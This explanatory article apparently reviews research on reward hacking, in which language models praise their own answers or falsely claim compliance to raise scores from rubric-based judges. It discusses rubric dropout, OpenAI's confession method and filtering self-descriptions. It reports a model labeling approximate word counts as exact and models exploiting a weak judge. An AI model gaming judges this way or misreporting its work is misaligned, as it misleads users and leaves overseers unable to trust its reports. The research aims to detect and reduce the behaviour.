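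The researchers also found a way to spot bad incentives before training. They edited finished answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the ordinary rubric, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about a point, so the drop from deleting the advice was no larger than noise.

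A developer could do the same with the four example sentences, adding each to finished work where it is true or false, as the test requires. If adding "This is an excellent, complete fix" raises the reward, or adding "I haven't tried this on Windows" lowers it, the developer knows what training is likely to teach. This costs far less than training a model and discovering the problem afterwards.

### Varying the rubric

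A model can more easily exploit a weakness in a rubric that never changes. *Rubric Dropout* therefore removed a random share of the criteria at each training step. It scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B late in training, with about half of the criteria removed at each step. A stronger judge not used in training graded the responses with the full rubric.

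| | Ordinary training | Half the criteria removed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions: stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical questions: criteria only the training judge approved | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science questions: stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science questions: criteria only the training judge approved | 37.3% | 29.5% |

The method takes few resources and seems to help, although the training judge still gave a lot of undeserved credit. Training with 60% of the criteria removed did slightly worse than ordinary training on the medical questions. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

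Randomly removing grading criteria may do little against general boasts. Suppose a specific false claim gains 5 undeserved points on one criterion, while a false general boast gains 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of removal, both statements gain 2.5 points on average. But the specific claim gains either 0 or 5 points, a standard deviation of 2.5, while the boast's gain varies less, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

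The researchers suggest that removing criteria works by making narrow tricks an unreliable source of reward, though they treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. If they are right, the model should become less inclined to write "The partition function is derived", but perhaps not "This answer meets every requirement", because the second claim can earn a little reward from whichever criteria remain. The study didn't test either kind of claim.

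Anyone combining this method with a rule against self-praise should also exempt the rule from removal, because otherwise it would be missing from about half of the training steps.

### Rewarding the report separately

All of these methods put the answer and the model's description of it into one score, so an honest admission can lower the reward for the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two:

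1. The model answers the user, and the answer earns a reward in the usual way.
2. A further message asks the model for a "confession". This is a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

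For example, suppose a false claim of compliance raises an answer's score from 0.6 to 1.0, and a confession earns 1 point if it is honest and 0 if it is not.

| | Honest confession | Dishonest confession |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the false claim | 1.0 + 1 = 2.0 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Answer without it | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

An honest confession always increases the model's reward, but the false claim still adds 0.4 points, so training makes the confession honest without removing the claim from the answer. Willison (2026) quotes a post by Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI that compares the method to an anonymous tip line. Unlike a person who reports their own misconduct, the model gets a reward for the report and keeps what it gained from the misconduct.

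OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. In one task, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence with the required word count, although its reasoning showed that it was only approximating the counts. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

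On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, a total that includes cases where it did nothing wrong. The share of its failures that it didn't confess to depends on how often it failed. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions half the time, and 44% if it did so 10% of the time. The tests were meant to make failures common, so 8.8% is probably closer.

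In an experiment more relevant to self-praise, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which seemed to improve but got worse. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with supporting evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that a judge will accept. This is plausible when the evidence is in the answer, as with a word count. It might be less true of a claim about something the judge can't see, such as whether an agent opened a file.

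Confessions also can't reveal mistakes that the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that nearly all the failures that confessions missed came from real confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. The trial was also small, and OpenAI doesn't present it as proof that the method will keep working with much more training.

A developer who uses the confession to correct the answer's score could undo the benefit. In the example above, suppose the reward model detects only 30% of dishonest confessions. A dishonest confession then scores 0.7 on average, just 0.3 less than an honest one. If confessing also removes the 0.4 points the model gained from its false claim, the model scores higher by hiding the claim (1.7 points) than by admitting it (1.6).

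A safer option is to use confessions to find out which tricks work on the judge, then improve the judge. The developer could also show the confession to the user, who would otherwise see only the answer and its false word counts. Neither option lowers the score of the answer that the model confessed about.

### Hiding self-descriptions from the judge

Developers could also remove self-descriptions before the judge reads the answer. Huang and colleagues' filter already copies out the passage it flags, so they could delete that passage instead of giving the whole response a zero. The self-praise would then not raise the score, and deleting a passage by mistake would usually lower the score much less than a mistaken zero would.

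None of the studies discussed here tested training that neither rewards nor penalizes self-praise. One likely weakness is that two responses that differ only in a boast would get the same score, so the model would keep boasting to users about as often as before. A mild penalty for length might slowly reduce the boasting.

Honest reports need different treatment, since deleting "I haven't tried this on Windows" would hide something the user needs to know. For an agent, the developer could have one judge grade the work without seeing the closing message, and another check that message against the log. The detailed procedure that Yang and colleagues tested would suit the second judge. The first score would cover the quality of the work and the second only the accuracy of the report, much as with confessions.

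Some tasks also require a self-description. If a user asks how the agent reached its conclusion, a judge that can't see the explanation can't grade the response properly.

### When the model finds a subtler cue

A penalty for one kind of self-praise may lead the model to find another way to impress the judge. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues' training experiments, where a student model wrote empty outlines after the researchers changed its teacher's instructions. The experiments didn't penalise self-praise, so they show only that a model can exploit a weak judge in more than one way.

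A model trained not to praise its own answers could easily use confident wording instead. A filter that looks for praise of the response won't flag "undoubtedly", and several model judges were more likely to choose a wrong answer when it was worded confidently. Rules that also discourage hedging, as Moonshot believes its own do, push the model further toward confident wording. The resulting answers could be more misleading than before, because a reader can easily discount "This is a high-quality response" but may not notice that "probably" is missing from a doubtful claim.

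Penalizing self-praise could also lead a model to make more specific false claims. If a model falsely writes "I checked each step against current guidelines", the sentence contains no praise, so it may pass a filter that would stop "This is an accurate answer". It also sounds more like evidence. Training that penalizes empty self-praise therefore also needs some way to check factual reports, or it may push models from boasting towards lying.

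A developer can watch for these changes by having a stronger judge regrade a sample of responses throughout training and by counting confident wording, caveats and unsupported reports as well as self-praise. If self-praise disappears but the gap between the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's keeps growing, the model has probably learned another shortcut.
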